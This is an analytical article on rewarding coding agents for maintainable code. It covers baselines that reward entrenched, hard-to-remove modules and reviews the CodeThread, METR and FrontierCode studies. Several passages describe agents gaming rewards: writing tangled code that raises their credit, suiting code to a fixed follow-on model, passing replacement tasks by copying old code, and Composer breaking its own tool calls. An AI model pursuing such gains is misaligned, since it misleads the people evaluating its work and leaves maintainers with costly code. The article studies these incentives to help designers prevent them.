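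In group training, the subtraction cancels out, because taking 120 off every attempt at the same task also lowers the group's average by 120. The averaged variant would give the same result here, since an agent that wrote the two modules equally often would have an average of (132 + 108) / 2 = 120, the same as the reference. The reference adds a zero point, which matters when somebody compares credit across different tasks or when the agent can choose not to write the code.

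### A baseline taken at month 6

A company might find it more natural to wait until the module is in use and then ask what it would lose by replacing it. At the end of month 6, the company compares keeping the agent's module for the next six months with paying to remove it and installing the reference module for the same period. For simplicity, the comparison omits the better module that becomes available in month 7.

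| | Clean module | Tangled module |
|---|---|---|
| Project value for the year | 132 | 108 |
| Same, with the reference module from the start | 120 | 120 |
| **Credit, baseline fixed in advance** | **+12** | **−12** |
| Months 7 to 12, agent's module stays | 60 | 54 |
| Months 7 to 12, reference swapped in | 48 − 12 = 36 | 48 − 60 = −12 |
| **Credit, baseline taken at month 6** | **24** | **66** |

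In general, the credit at month 6 is

6 × (monthly yield − 8) + removal cost

Of the tangled module's 66 points, 6 come from being better than the reference and 60 from being hard to remove. The removal effort counts only in the imagined version of the project, where it lowers the score. Because that score is subtracted from the real project's score, the agent gets a larger reward when its own work is harder to remove.

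This incentive to entrench is stronger than the one under a survival reward, where the tangled module needed a removal cost of 30 to last the year and gained nothing from a higher one. Here each extra point of removal cost adds a point of credit, with no upper limit. The tangled module still earns more credit if the better module is put back into both versions. The project then switches whenever switching is worth the removal cost, and the credits become 12 for the clean module and 42 for the tangled one.

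The month-6 formula has the form of a difference reward, but its second term depends on what the agent did in month 0, because that determined how hard the module would be to remove. This breaks the condition that makes a difference reward work. Wolpert and colleagues' theorem guarantees that D and G agree if the default replaces the agent's whole "effect set", meaning everything, at any time, that the agent's initial choice can change. That set includes the sixty callers that other people wrote around the module, so swapping out the module while leaving its callers in place replaces only part of the set.

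The company could leave out the removal cost and treat the swap as free. The clean module would then earn 12 and the tangled one 6, which is the right order. The agent would no longer gain or lose by adding callers. But it would prefer a tangled module to the clean one whenever the tangled one yielded more than 10 points a month, while the project would be better off only if it yielded more than 11.

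The credit formula in the wildfire benchmark has a mild form of the same flaw. Each step's baseline starts from the current fire, which partly depends on the agent's earlier choices. An agent that puts out a small fire immediately can earn no further credit for it, so in principle it could gain by letting the fire grow first. The trained agents did reduce burning, so this incentive evidently didn't dominate, but the formula doesn't rule it out.

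Castellini and colleagues leave the same issue unaddressed in their proof. They add up difference rewards over a whole episode and treat the total they subtract as independent of the agent's current action, but the later terms in that total depend on later situations, which the action can change. COMA's formula avoids this problem because it compares the possible actions from the situation before the agent acts and counts the effects of each through the end of the episode. Its weakness is that those effects have to be predicted, and the predictions may be poor.

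### Managers who make themselves costly to replace

Economists have described this incentive in company managers. In *Management Entrenchment*, Shleifer and Vishny (1989) model a manager who decides how much of the shareholders' money to invest in a line of business that the manager runs better than any likely successor would. The board negotiates the manager's pay after the money is spent.

Let I be the amount invested, p the cost per unit, and B(I) the profit it brings per unit of managerial ability, with each further unit of investment adding less. The current manager has ability a and the best alternative has a lower ability b. The company is worth a·B(I) − pI under the current manager and b·B(I) − pI under the successor, who can't recover the money by selling the assets. Pay is an increasing function f of the difference in profits:

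pay = f((a − b) · B(I))

The cost pI has dropped out, because the company has spent it whoever is in charge. The best investment for the company, before pay, is the one where another unit brings in exactly what it costs, a·B′(I) = p. A manager who owns a share β of the company instead chooses the amount at which

β · (a·B′(I) − p) + (1 − β) · f′ · (a − b) · B′(I) = 0

The second part is positive, so the first must be negative, which means that the manager invests past the point where the company gains.

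For example, suppose a specialized plant costs 10 and raises profits by 8 under the current manager but by only 2 under a successor. The company loses 2 by building it. But the gap between profits under the two managers widens by 6, and if the manager is paid half of the gap, the manager gets 3 more. Shareholders lose 5 in total, including the extra pay. The manager would have to own more than 60% of the company for the loss on those shares to exceed the raise.

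The model relies on several assumptions:

- The board doesn't block the investment, perhaps because it can't judge it in time.
- The company can't undo the investment cheaply. Hiring extra staff wouldn't entrench a manager, since a successor could dismiss them.
- The manager is better than the successor at running this particular investment.
- The manager owns only a small part of the company.

The month-6 baseline satisfies the first two almost exactly. A reviewer often can't recognize entrenchment in a pull request, and the code is hard to undo because removing it takes so much work. The company also calculates the author's credit afterward, from the gap between keeping the author's work and replacing it, so anything that widens the gap raises the credit. One difference is that the manager has to stay on to be worth more than the successor, whereas a tangled module stays hard to replace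 even if its author never touches it again.

The third assumption matters when an agent keeps working on the same codebase. Shleifer and Vishny give the example of a secretary who keeps files in a way nobody else can figure out. Suppose the online shop next wants a loyalty discount worth 20 points, and the company credits the agent with its result minus what a reference author would achieve in the same codebase. If the pricing module is clean, the reference author manages 18 and the agent earns 2. If only the agent understands the module, the reference author manages 5 and the agent earns 15. The designer fixed this baseline before the loyalty task, but the agent had already shaped it during the previous task. To remove the incentive to write code that only the agent understands, the designer would have to start the comparison before the agent's first change and count the project's total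 results across all tasks.

Shleifer and Vishny suggest that companies can limit the damage by rationing investment funds, choosing managers whose own interests suit the company, or promising generous severance pay, so that managers lose less if they are replaced. They acknowledge that rationing also blocks some good projects, and that it would be very hard to rule out a simpler explanation, that managers just like the projects they choose.

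In the model, the waste arises because a manager can't credibly promise in advance not to exploit a strong position later. The designer of a training program is better placed than a board, because the designer can set the baseline at the start and have the program keep to it. The designer will still be tempted to recalculate the baseline later, since estimating the work needed to replace a module today is much easier than estimating what another author would have written a year ago.

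### Who the reference author is

With an early baseline, a weak reference raises every module's credit without changing their ranking. If the default were to write nothing, the project would get no value for six months and then 84 points from the better module. The clean module would earn +48 and the tangled one +24, so an agent that must write one of the two would have the same incentive to write the clean one as before.

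The choice of baseline matters when the agent can avoid the work, as Composer did when it asked questions to put off risky edits. Suppose declining the pricing task earns zero and the reference author then does the work. With the baseline at 120, an agent that could produce only the tangled module would do best to decline, and the project would be 12 points better off. With the baseline at 84, the agent would write the tangled module and earn 24.

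A weak reference also distorts comparisons between tasks. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for teams of language models. Measuring an agent's credit by deleting the agent, instead of replacing its message with another plausible one, shifts the credit of all its possible messages at that point by the same amount. Those messages keep their ranking, but the shift varies between decisions, so credits from different decisions are no longer comparable. An agent rewarded by total credit, or a company choosing work for it, would favour tasks on which the reference author is poor. This problem differs from entrenchment, but the reward still depends on something other than the value of the work.

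Anyone who gains from a flattering comparison, such as a company that uses its agent's credit to sell it, therefore shouldn't choose the reference. Taking the reference from the agent's own past work avoids the need for outside judgement. *Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control* (Huang, 2027) does this for simulated cars, drawing each default at random from the agent's past actions so that the default keeps up as the agent improves. For code, if the reference were based on last month's work, bad work this month would also raise next month's credit. A model trained with each task scored separately would have no reason to exploit this, but an agent rewarded over many months would.

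### Replaying a codebase's history

To compute the early baseline, we would need to know how the year would have gone if the project had begun with another author's module. Programs can already generate such alternatives for a single work session. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) save the state of a repository at up to four points while a coding agent works. They restore each point, have the agent try a different action, and let it finish. The credit for the original action is the original result minus the new one, where the result is 1 if the final tests pass and 0 if they fail. The new result serves as the baseline, and the original action can't influence it because each replay starts just before that action.

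The trained model solved 41.7% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.7% for ordinary training with the same hardware and the same time. The reruns increased the full training from 188 to 321 hours of graphics-processor time. In a smaller experiment, the advantage disappeared when saving, restoring and rerunning took four times as much compute. The method also relies on tasks that behave the same way each time, and the reruns stop at the final tests, so they include no maintenance.

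A year of maintenance is different because people take part in it. Chen and colleagues guarantee an exact rerun only if everything that affects what happens next is either recorded, so that the program can restore it, or random in a known way, so that the program can draw it again. A repository's history records every change to the code, but not why a maintainer put off a rewrite, which features customers would have asked for if the first version had been better, or who would have called the reference module's functions.

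Other agents could act as the maintainers in a simulation of the year. The wildfire result suggests giving both histories the same feature requests and the same outages, so that luck doesn't obscure the difference between the modules. But the agent would then learn to write code that simulated maintainers find easy to replace. If they could trace sixty callers in a minute, they could quickly remove tangled code that would take people weeks to remove, and the reward would no longer discourage writing it.

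Group training doesn't need a reference author, but it still needs a year of project history for each attempt. A project merges only one of the attempts in a group, so the outcomes of the rest have to be obtained some other way. A year may also be too short. If no better module arrived before month 12, neither history would include a removal, and a tangled module that yielded 11 points a month would beat the clean one by 132 to 120, even though removing it later would take away 60 points. A comparison that takes less work replaces the year with a single follow-on task, as CodeThread does with agents' and humans' code in real repositories.

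## CodeThread: comparing agent code with human code by the next task

CodeThread is an experiment that gives an AI agent the same task twice, once on top of code a person wrote and once on top of code an agent wrote. Patel, Hou and colleagues published it in June 2026 in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* and found that agents fail more often when they start from an agent's code. They present it as a way to evaluate agents and don't propose it as a reward. But it measures downstream quality (how well code serves the people and agents who later run, change or extend it) without waiting to see whether anyone removes the code.

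### Splitting one problem into two tasks

Patel and colleagues take problems from benchmarks like SWE-bench, where each problem consists of a codebase, a written issue for the agent to resolve, and tests that check the result. They turn each problem into a pair of tasks:

1. They delete the bodies of a few functions (about 3.5 per problem on average) but keep the signatures, the lines that give each function's name and inputs.
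2. A language model describes what the missing code did, and the agent writes it again. The developers' original code serves as the human version.
3. They run the project's tests on the agent's version. It has to pass every test of the existing behaviour and fail every test for the issue, so that it restores the old code without solving the next task early.
4. The agent tries to resolve the original issue, starting from the human version in one run and from the agent's version in another.

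The original issue is now a follow-on task, a later task that an agent does on top of someone else's code. Here, either a person or an earlier run of the same model wrote that code. The issue, the tests and the model are the same in both runs, so any difference in success, apart from chance, comes from who wrote the earlier code.

The instructions for the first task are detailed. In one example, from the astronomy library Astropy, the missing function joins two matrices side by side, and the instructions list the inputs, the errors to raise, and four calculation steps. An agent that follows these steps makes few design decisions, so the experiment may understate how much agents' code differs from people's when agents choose the design themselves.

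### Lower success on agents' code

The experiment used 1,377 problems from four benchmarks, covering 78 repositories and ten programming languages. The four models were Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5, which are no longer the strongest available. Each model's code passed the filter on a different set of problems, so the main comparison uses the 406 problems where all four models' code passed.

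Success was lower on the agent's code than on human code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The biggest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro, which contains longer changes to professional codebases. GPT-5 did better on its own code on two benchmarks, by 3.1 and 0.8 points. On FeatBench, a set of feature requests, Claude gained 6.2 points and MiniMax did equally well on both kinds of code. The comparison includes only 16 FeatBench problems, so Claude's gain is one extra success, and GPT-5's 12.5-point drop there is two fewer.

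The average drop in success rate was largest for refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) and smallest for bug fixes. The table shows the change from human code to the agent's own, in percentage points. The bottom row combines the published figures.

| Follow-on task | Problems | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 210 | −7.62 | +0.48 | −3.81 | −5.24 | −4.05 |
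| New features | 104 | −2.88 | −2.88 | −15.38 | −3.85 | −6.25 |
| Refactoring | 70 | −7.14 | +2.86 | −15.71 | −12.86 | −8.21 |
| Features and refactoring | 22 | −4.55 | 0.00 | −18.18 | −4.55 | −6.82 |
| All | 406 | −6.16 | 0.00 | −9.61 | −6.16 | −5.48 |

The penalty seems to depend on the model. Over all 406 problems, GPT-5 succeeded exactly as often on its own code as on human code. Patel and colleagues suggest that its gains on two benchmarks may reflect its lower success on human code, which left less room for a drop. But GPT-5 solved 46% of the problems when it started from human code, so its success rate had plenty of room to fall.

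In the full results, 454 pairs of runs were discordant, meaning that the agent succeeded on one version and failed on the other. In 64.3% of them, it succeeded on the human code. If authorship made no difference, the split would be about even, so the overall effect is probably real, although the agent succeeded only on the agent-written code in the other 162 pairs.

### Small changes in behaviour

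To find out what predicted failure on the agent's code, Patel and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each feature changes the odds of an outcome, to 405 of the discordant cases. Static maintainability metrics, which a program calculates from the text of the code, mostly didn't help. The number of paths through the agent's first version, its nesting depth, its length and its operator count did not predict which version the agent would fail on.

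When the agent's first version changed how the code checks its inputs or handles errors, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high. The odds were also higher when the agent's follow-on edit to its own code was longer than its edit to the human code, though the longer edit may be more a symptom of trouble than a cause. They were also higher when other models usually solved the problem.

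For example, the human code might raise an error when a value is missing, while the agent's code continues with an empty value. The first task's tests pass either way. The difference causes trouble only when later work depends on it, as with the alphabetical product list in the online shop.

Such changes account for a minority of the failures. Patel and colleagues had a language model examine 262 cases in which only the human version led to success and the agent's first version differed in more than style. The model traced the failing test to the difference in 20.6% of cases and classified the failure as unrelated in 74.4%. A reward based on complexity scores or error handling would have missed most of the problem.

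### Whether working code carries a cost

A later experiment suggests that agents' code causes trouble for later changes mainly when it is already broken. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, took 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents made the second and third changes twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of their own. Their success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own changes, almost the same as the average gap in CodeThread.

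Unlike CodeThread, this experiment includes a check for differences due to chance. Both runs of the first change started from identical code, and their success rates differed by only 1.8 points, in the opposite direction.

Pan and colleagues also kept earlier work that was wrong, so in two-thirds of the cases the agent started from code that already failed tests for earlier changes. When the inherited code passed all of those tests, the gap on the new task shrank to 1.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.0 points worse to 1.1 points better.

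CodeThread's average drop of 5.48 points is outside that interval, even though it also kept only code that passed the tests. The difference might be because Pan and colleagues used newer models and because 55 of their 200 later tasks were unrelated to the earlier changes. The drop from building on agents' working code is probably small for some models and substantial for others.

Neither experiment covers people who inherit agents' code. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), an experiment with 151 participants, developers extended programs that other participants had written with or without an AI assistant. The time they took and the quality of the result did not differ significantly between the two kinds of program. But a person was in charge of the original code, so the finding may not apply to code that an agent wrote alone.

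### Longer chains of changes

Design problems may take more than one follow-on task to show up. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lets agents work on a codebase for up to 20 rounds. In each of its 100 tasks, the agents start from one version of a real project and work toward the version its developers reached an average of 233 days and 71 commits later. In each round, an "architect" agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a "programmer" agent changes the code. The next round starts from the resulting code, so the agents have to build on any shortcuts they took earlier.

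After round i, the codebase gets a score aᵢ, which is the share of the gap in passing tests that the agents have closed. It is negative if fewer tests pass than at the start. The overall score is a weighted average:

EvoScore = Σ γⁱaᵢ / Σ γⁱ

When γ is above 1, later rounds count for more. Suppose one agent scores 0.6 in each of three rounds, and another scores 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. With γ = 1, the first agent wins by 0.60 to 0.57. With γ = 2, the second wins by 0.71 to 0.60.

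Most of the 20 models tested completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking a previously passing test. Only two models, both versions of Claude Opus, did so on more than half. On the problems they solved, all 20 models also did worse than human developers on a static maintainability index, but CodeThread's results are a reason to give that index little weight.

SWE-CI starts with code that people designed, while in *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) agents write programs from scratch and extend them over three to eight checkpoints. The instructions describe only the program's external behavior. One program first searches Python files, then has to handle JavaScript and C++, and later Go, Rust and Java. An agent that built the first version around Python has to undo that choice.

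None of the 15 agents solved any of the 36 problems from start to finish. The best agent passed all the tests at 14.8% of the 196 checkpoints. Each checkpoint includes the tests from earlier ones, so one early bug can fail every later checkpoint. Without the earlier tests, the best score was 28.1%.

Orlanski and colleagues also measure "structural erosion", or how much of a program's complexity is concentrated in a few functions. They give each function a mass, which is the number of independent paths through it times the square root of its length in lines. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with more than ten paths. For example, if a program has one 100-line function with 20 paths (mass 200) and ten 16-line functions with 3 paths each (total mass 120), its erosion is 200/320, or 62.5%.

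Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of 473 human repositories, and the agents' code was twice as eroded on average. The human repositories contain different programs, though, so this is a weaker comparison than giving agents and humans the same task.

*SWE-Milestone* (2026) reports that agents score over 80% on isolated tasks but 38% in continuous development, where tasks build on their earlier work. In SWE-CI and SlopCodeBench, a late failure may come from the code the agent inherited or from a harder task. CodeThread can separate these causes because it holds the follow-on task fixed and changes only the starting code.

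### Follow-on success as a reward

Suppose a training program based its reward on the outcome of the follow-on task. An agent writes the pricing module for the online shop, and the program checks that the module passes its tests. A fixed follow-on agent then tries to add a loyalty discount. The first agent gets a reward of 1 if the follow-on agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. In group training, every attempt at the module would face the same follow-on task, so the program wouldn't need a human-written version as a baseline.

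This reward gives no credit for how long code stays in place. The follow-on task can happen within hours, whether or not anyone would have kept the module for a year, so code that is hard to remove doesn't earn more by lasting longer. The agent also doesn't gain by making a module hard to replace, whereas it would if the baseline were taken at month 6.

The reward removes the author's incentive to make the pricing module hard to replace, but it doesn't discourage the author from doing so. Adding the loyalty discount changes only code inside the module. The sixty callers still get a price back, and the private data format still works, so the follow-on agent may do equally well with the clean module and the tangled one. The shared discount variable would matter only if a test checked that the checkout and the emails still agreed.

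Code can also be messy without lowering agents' success rates. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), who work for SonarSource, which sells code-quality tools, made messy copies of tidy codebases and tidy copies of messy ones, with the same behaviour. To make code messier, their agents folded helper functions back into their callers, duplicated logic and added dead code. Claude Code passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the tidy versions and 92.1% on the messy ones.

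On the tidy code, however, the agent used 7 to 8% fewer tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. A reward could count effort as well as success, but effort is noisy too. In ten runs of the same task on the same code, the run that read the most tokens typically read about 2.5 times as many as the run that read the fewest.

Rewarding code that is easy to extend may also encourage an agent to add options and hooks for features nobody has requested, in the hope that the follow-on task will need one. CodeThread discards code that already solves the follow-on task, but this filter wouldn't catch half-built features. Code that is easy to extend can also become hard to remove. If the pricing module has its own plug-in system, each new discount is easy to add but also depends on that system. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a trained agent would write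 code like this.

### Limits of a single follow-on task

CodeThread's tasks would make a poor test of entanglement between modules because they keep the function signatures. The agent doesn't decide how to divide the work into functions, what the functions take as input, or how the rest of the program calls them. Those decisions strongly affect how many callers and how much shared state someone replacing the code has to deal with. A reward would need tasks more like SlopCodeBench's, which leave the internal structure to the agent.

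A two-step sequence is also short. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, the gap grew from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third. One of their cases shows how a problem can stay hidden. An agent had to make a scheduling library work with a newer version of Python. The developer had defined a substitute for a missing function once, for the whole module, while the agent fixed only the places the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that change and the next one. By the third change, newer code relied on the shared definition, and 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version.

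Patel and colleagues ran each case once, which is reasonable for an average over hundreds of problems but is weak evidence about any one piece of code. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran agents ten times on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and found that even the average score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between identical runs.

Suppose the follow-on agent succeeds 60% of the time with the clean module and 50% of the time with the tangled one. With one run each, the clean module wins 30% of comparisons, the tangled one wins 20%, and the rest are ties. The tangled module therefore wins 40% of the comparisons that aren't ties. Measuring this ten-point gap reliably for one pair of modules would take nearly 400 runs of each. Training averages over many tasks, so the noise would slow learning without biasing it, but every run is a full agent session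 that costs money.

An author could also learn to write code that suits one particular follow-on model. In the tests in *Handoff Debt* (2026), one model took over another's unfinished work, and the most useful form of handover notes depended on which model took over. In CodeThread, the follow-on agent is the same model as the author, so code that only this model can work with easily would score well. A frozen follow-on model would also give the author a fixed target to exploit. Choosing the follow-on agent at random from several models would make this harder, although models with similar training may be able to work easily with the same strange code.

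### Replacing the module as a follow-on task

A second kind of follow-on task would require an agent to replace the module, which would give the module's author a reason to keep it easy to remove. In the online shop, several agents would first add features around the pricing module, so that callers and stored orders can build up. Another agent would then have to install a different pricing engine and delete the old module while keeping the shop running and the old orders readable.

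Suppose the replacement agent has a budget of 30 points of removal work, on the scale of the twelve-month example. It can replace the clean module, which takes 12 points of work to remove, but not the tangled one, which takes 60. If both modules pass the loyalty-discount task, the clean one scores 2 in total and the tangled one scores 1. They would tie if the loyalty-discount task were the only test.

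A fixed budget affects only authors near the limit, since reducing the work of removal from 60 to 40 would still earn nothing extra. Scoring the amount of work would reward every reduction, but the scores would be subject to the noise that Trivedi and Schmitt found. A replacement task also tests whether a successor can take over the module's job, which deleting the code to see what breaks does not.

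The replacement agent might cheat. *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents move whole codebases to a new language or set of tools, notes that agents can pass behaviour tests by keeping or copying the original code. The training program would have to check that the old module is gone and that the new one isn't a copy. The benchmark also gives six independent agents an hour each to write tests that compare the old and new versions. Tests like these might reveal that the invoice page relies on alphabetical order, which the project's own tests could easily miss.

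A useful module can be hard to replace for good reasons. Comparing attempts at the same task helps, because each attempt has to do the same job. But if one attempt works so well that other agents build more on top of it, its author will lose points on the replacement task. The designer would have to give the module's usefulness enough weight to offset that loss. Tests alone are a poor guide to usefulness, since code can pass all of them and still be something a maintainer wouldn't merge.

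## Maintainers' merge decisions: METR's blind review and FrontierCode

Maintainers reject much of the agent-written code that passes tests. In March 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of how much they reject. Maintainers reviewed agents' pull requests without being told who had written each one. A few months later Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, turned maintainers' standards into a benchmark called FrontierCode. A training program could use either maintainers' decisions or FrontierCode results as a reward. Both are available when the agent delivers the code, so neither would reward the agent for code that stays in place. But the agent would still gain from whatever impresses the reviewer, who may not notice tangled code.

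### Reviewing pull requests blind

METR recruited four active maintainers of open-source projects, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests that five AI models had written for problems in SWE-bench Verified. METR uploaded each pull request to a private copy of the project as it was at the time of the original problem. The maintainer either accepted it or requested changes, and said whether the code failed to solve the problem, broke something else, or fell short on quality.

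An agent's usual score on this benchmark is the share of problems on which its code passes the tests. METR found that the share on which a maintainer would also merge the code was 24.2 percentage points lower on average, after adjusting for how strict the reviewers were. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the pull requests that passed. The difference looks even larger when measured in working time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet succeeds half the time on problems that take a person about 50 minutes when judged by the tests, but only on problems that take about 8 minutes when judged by maintainers.

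Maintainers objected to more than style. Some pull requests passed the tests without fixing the problem, and others broke unrelated code. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Claude models.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any code that failed the tests. That seems reasonable, because in a side check of 27 problems, a valid fix failed the tests in only one.

### Rejecting code that projects had already merged

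The reviewers also received 47 human-written pull requests that the projects had already merged, and they accepted about 68% of them. METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68, so an adjusted rate of 100% means the agent's code was accepted as often as the merged human code.

Suppose an agent passes the tests on 60% of problems and a maintainer would merge its code for 24% of them all. The adjusted merge rate is 24% / 0.68, or about 35%, so the gap narrows from 36 points to 25. In METR's data, the average gap was 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it.

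The adjustment treats every refusal of merged human code as a reviewer's mistake, and assumes that reviewers also wrongly refuse about a third of the agents' mergeable code. Some of the refusals may have been correct, since projects do merge flawed code. METR's error margins also leave out the uncertainty in the acceptance rate for human code. That rate comes from only 47 pull requests, so the true rate could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, and the gap in the example would still be 16 to 30 points.

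The disagreement adds noise to a reward that depends on one reviewer's verdict. Suppose a reviewer accepts a good module 68% of the time and a poor one 20% of the time. The 20% is invented, because all 47 human changes in METR's test had been merged, so the test couldn't measure how often reviewers accept code that their colleagues would refuse. With one verdict on each module, the good one wins 54% of comparisons, the poor one wins 6%, and the rest are ties. If three reviewers decide on each module by majority vote and their errors are independent, the good one wins 68% and the poor one 3%. Such errors slow training but don't push the agent in the wrong direction.

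A reviewer's fixed tastes can bias what the agent learns. If a maintainer always asks for shorter functions, the agent will learn to write shorter functions, whether or not they help anyone, and further verdicts from the same maintainer won't correct this. METR's results can't separate error from taste. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points on scikit-learn, 23.3 on Sphinx and 43.1 on pytest, but Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so pytest may have stricter standards or a stricter reviewer.

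A graded score would probably be steadier than a yes or no. The maintainers also rated how close each pull request was to being mergeable, and the human-written ones averaged about 90%. Around 85% of those scored at least 80%, so many of the refusals were over finishing touches. The agents' shortfall remained when METR counted 80% as a pass.

METR's maintainers reviewed several different solutions to the same problem, and METR found no sign that they became harsher or more lenient over time. A training program would show a reviewer many attempts at the same task, and this result suggests, at least on a small scale, that the repetition would not change the reviewer's standards.

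### Limits of the study

The newest model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, dates from 2025, and much stronger models have since come out. METR warns that newer models might give different results, so the 24 points shouldn't be read as a current estimate. METR also doesn't claim that the agents couldn't write mergeable code. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a pull request after review, and better prompting might have fixed many of the problems.

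The review differed from ordinary work in other ways. Maintainers couldn't run the project's automatic checks, although METR told them the code had passed a set of tests. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. Maintainers may have recognised some of the human changes, which were already part of the projects, and may have guessed from the style which code came from an AI.

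The study's main limitation as evidence about entrenchment is that the changes were small. The human solutions in the sample changed about 17 lines on average. A fix that small can be wrong or ugly, but it can't acquire sixty callers and its own data format. The study is therefore good evidence that maintainers notice things that tests miss, but much weaker evidence about whether they would notice a tangled module.

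### Turning a maintainer's standards into a rubric

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for which more than 20 maintainers wrote down in advance what they would require, instead of reading each agent's code. The benchmark has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects, and each task took a maintainer over 40 hours to prepare. The requests are short, so the agent has to infer the rest from the codebase and its guidelines, as a human contributor would.

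For each task, the maintainer writes a list of criteria. Some are blockers, which a solution must meet to be merged, and others cover qualities, such as readability, that aren't required for merging. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. For example, if the blockers carry 60% of the weight, readability 25% and type safety 15%, a solution that meets every criterion except readability scores 75%.

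The division between the two lists therefore matters for criteria about how easily code can be removed. If "other files use only the module's entry point" is a non-blocking criterion worth 10%, an agent can ignore it and lose a tenth of the score. Making it a blocker prevents the agent from compensating with better style.

The table lists the checks that Lu and colleagues describe. The last column applies them to the tangled pricing module from the online shop.

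| What the check covers | How it works | What it would catch in the tangled module |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Hidden tests run on the agent's code; for open-ended tasks, a language model first adapts the tests or the code so that they fit together | Nothing, as long as the prices are right |
| Build and style | The project's own commands run on the code | Nothing, unless the project has a rule against such links |
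| The agent's own tests | They run on the old code, where they have to fail | Nothing |
| Scope | Limits apply to which files change, how many lines change and how much the code grows overall | Links that the agent itself adds across many files |
| Code quality | A language model compares the change with an instruction from the maintainer | Whatever the maintainer thought to ask about |

The limit on growth could even favour the tangled module, because a single entry point and a documented data format take extra lines, while letting the checkout read the module's internal variable takes almost none. Lu and colleagues give a sensible reason for the scope check, that a good change leaves unrelated code alone, but a line count doesn't distinguish padding from a well-made boundary.

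Each maintainer then tries to cheat their own rubric, acting as a lazy or hostile programmer who wants a wrong or incomplete solution to pass. Devin looks for further tricks. The maintainer also writes a valid solution with a different design, to check that the rubric isn't too rigid, and four solutions of varying quality, to check that the scores spread out. Lu and colleagues report a false-pass rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's.

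This is a better defence than most rewards have, but it has two weaknesses against entrenchment. The search targets wrong and incomplete solutions, but a tangled module may be both correct and complete. Training would also keep searching for much longer than an author can, as Cursor found when Composer began to break its own tool calls.

### Two patches with the same output

One FrontierCode task shows that a rubric can penalise code for making a later change harder. The task uses jsonschema, a C++ project that prints warnings from many places. The agent has to create one function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that adds the prefix "warning:" and sends the message to standard error, and then use that function for every warning.

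The maintainer's rubric requires the whole of a multi-line warning to go through `LOG_WARNING()`. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it and wrote the rest directly to standard error. Users see the same text either way, so a test that compares the output can't distinguish the two versions.

The difference appears when somebody changes the function, for example to send warnings to a log file. With the maintainer's version, a programmer only has to edit `LOG_WARNING()`. With Opus's version, the same edit sends the first line of each warning to the file, but the rest still goes to the screen. If there are twenty such warnings of three lines each, the programmer has forty more lines to find and fix. Lu and colleagues point out that the agent's code relies in each of these places on the two channels being the same, which may not stay true.

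Opus 4.8 had nothing to gain from this, so it isn't entrenchment in response to a reward. But like the tangled module, the code works, relies on an unstated assumption and leaves extra work for the next person. Because the criterion is a blocker, Opus's version scores zero on delivery, and nobody has to wait for the change to happen. The maintainer had to foresee the problem, though. A rubric for a larger task would need a criterion for every assumption that matters, and it would miss the ones nobody thinks of, which are those that surprise people later.

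### Scores from June to November 2026

When FrontierCode came out in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on its 50 hardest tasks, at 13.4%, and scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks. Within the month, Claude Fable 5 raised the best score on the hardest tasks to 29.3%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that this version of the benchmark distinguishes legitimate internet use from looking up sources that contain the solution, and gives flagged runs a zero.

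Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) describes a stricter version. It draws on 55% more repositories, and its tasks have 43% more blocking criteria. The reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. It also puts more emphasis on "thoroughness", or meeting requirements that the codebase implies but the request doesn't state. For example, if the request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a neighbouring one, the agent should fix both.

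The new criteria separated models that had scored similarly. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% on version 1.1 to 45.5% on version 2.0, while the open model Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. Larger tasks may explain part of the difference.

In 80% of FrontierCode's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged. In some cases, Cognition's reviewers had found subtle faults in the original, including one security hole. This supports a reading of METR's 68% in which some of the maintainers who rejected merged human code were right to do so.

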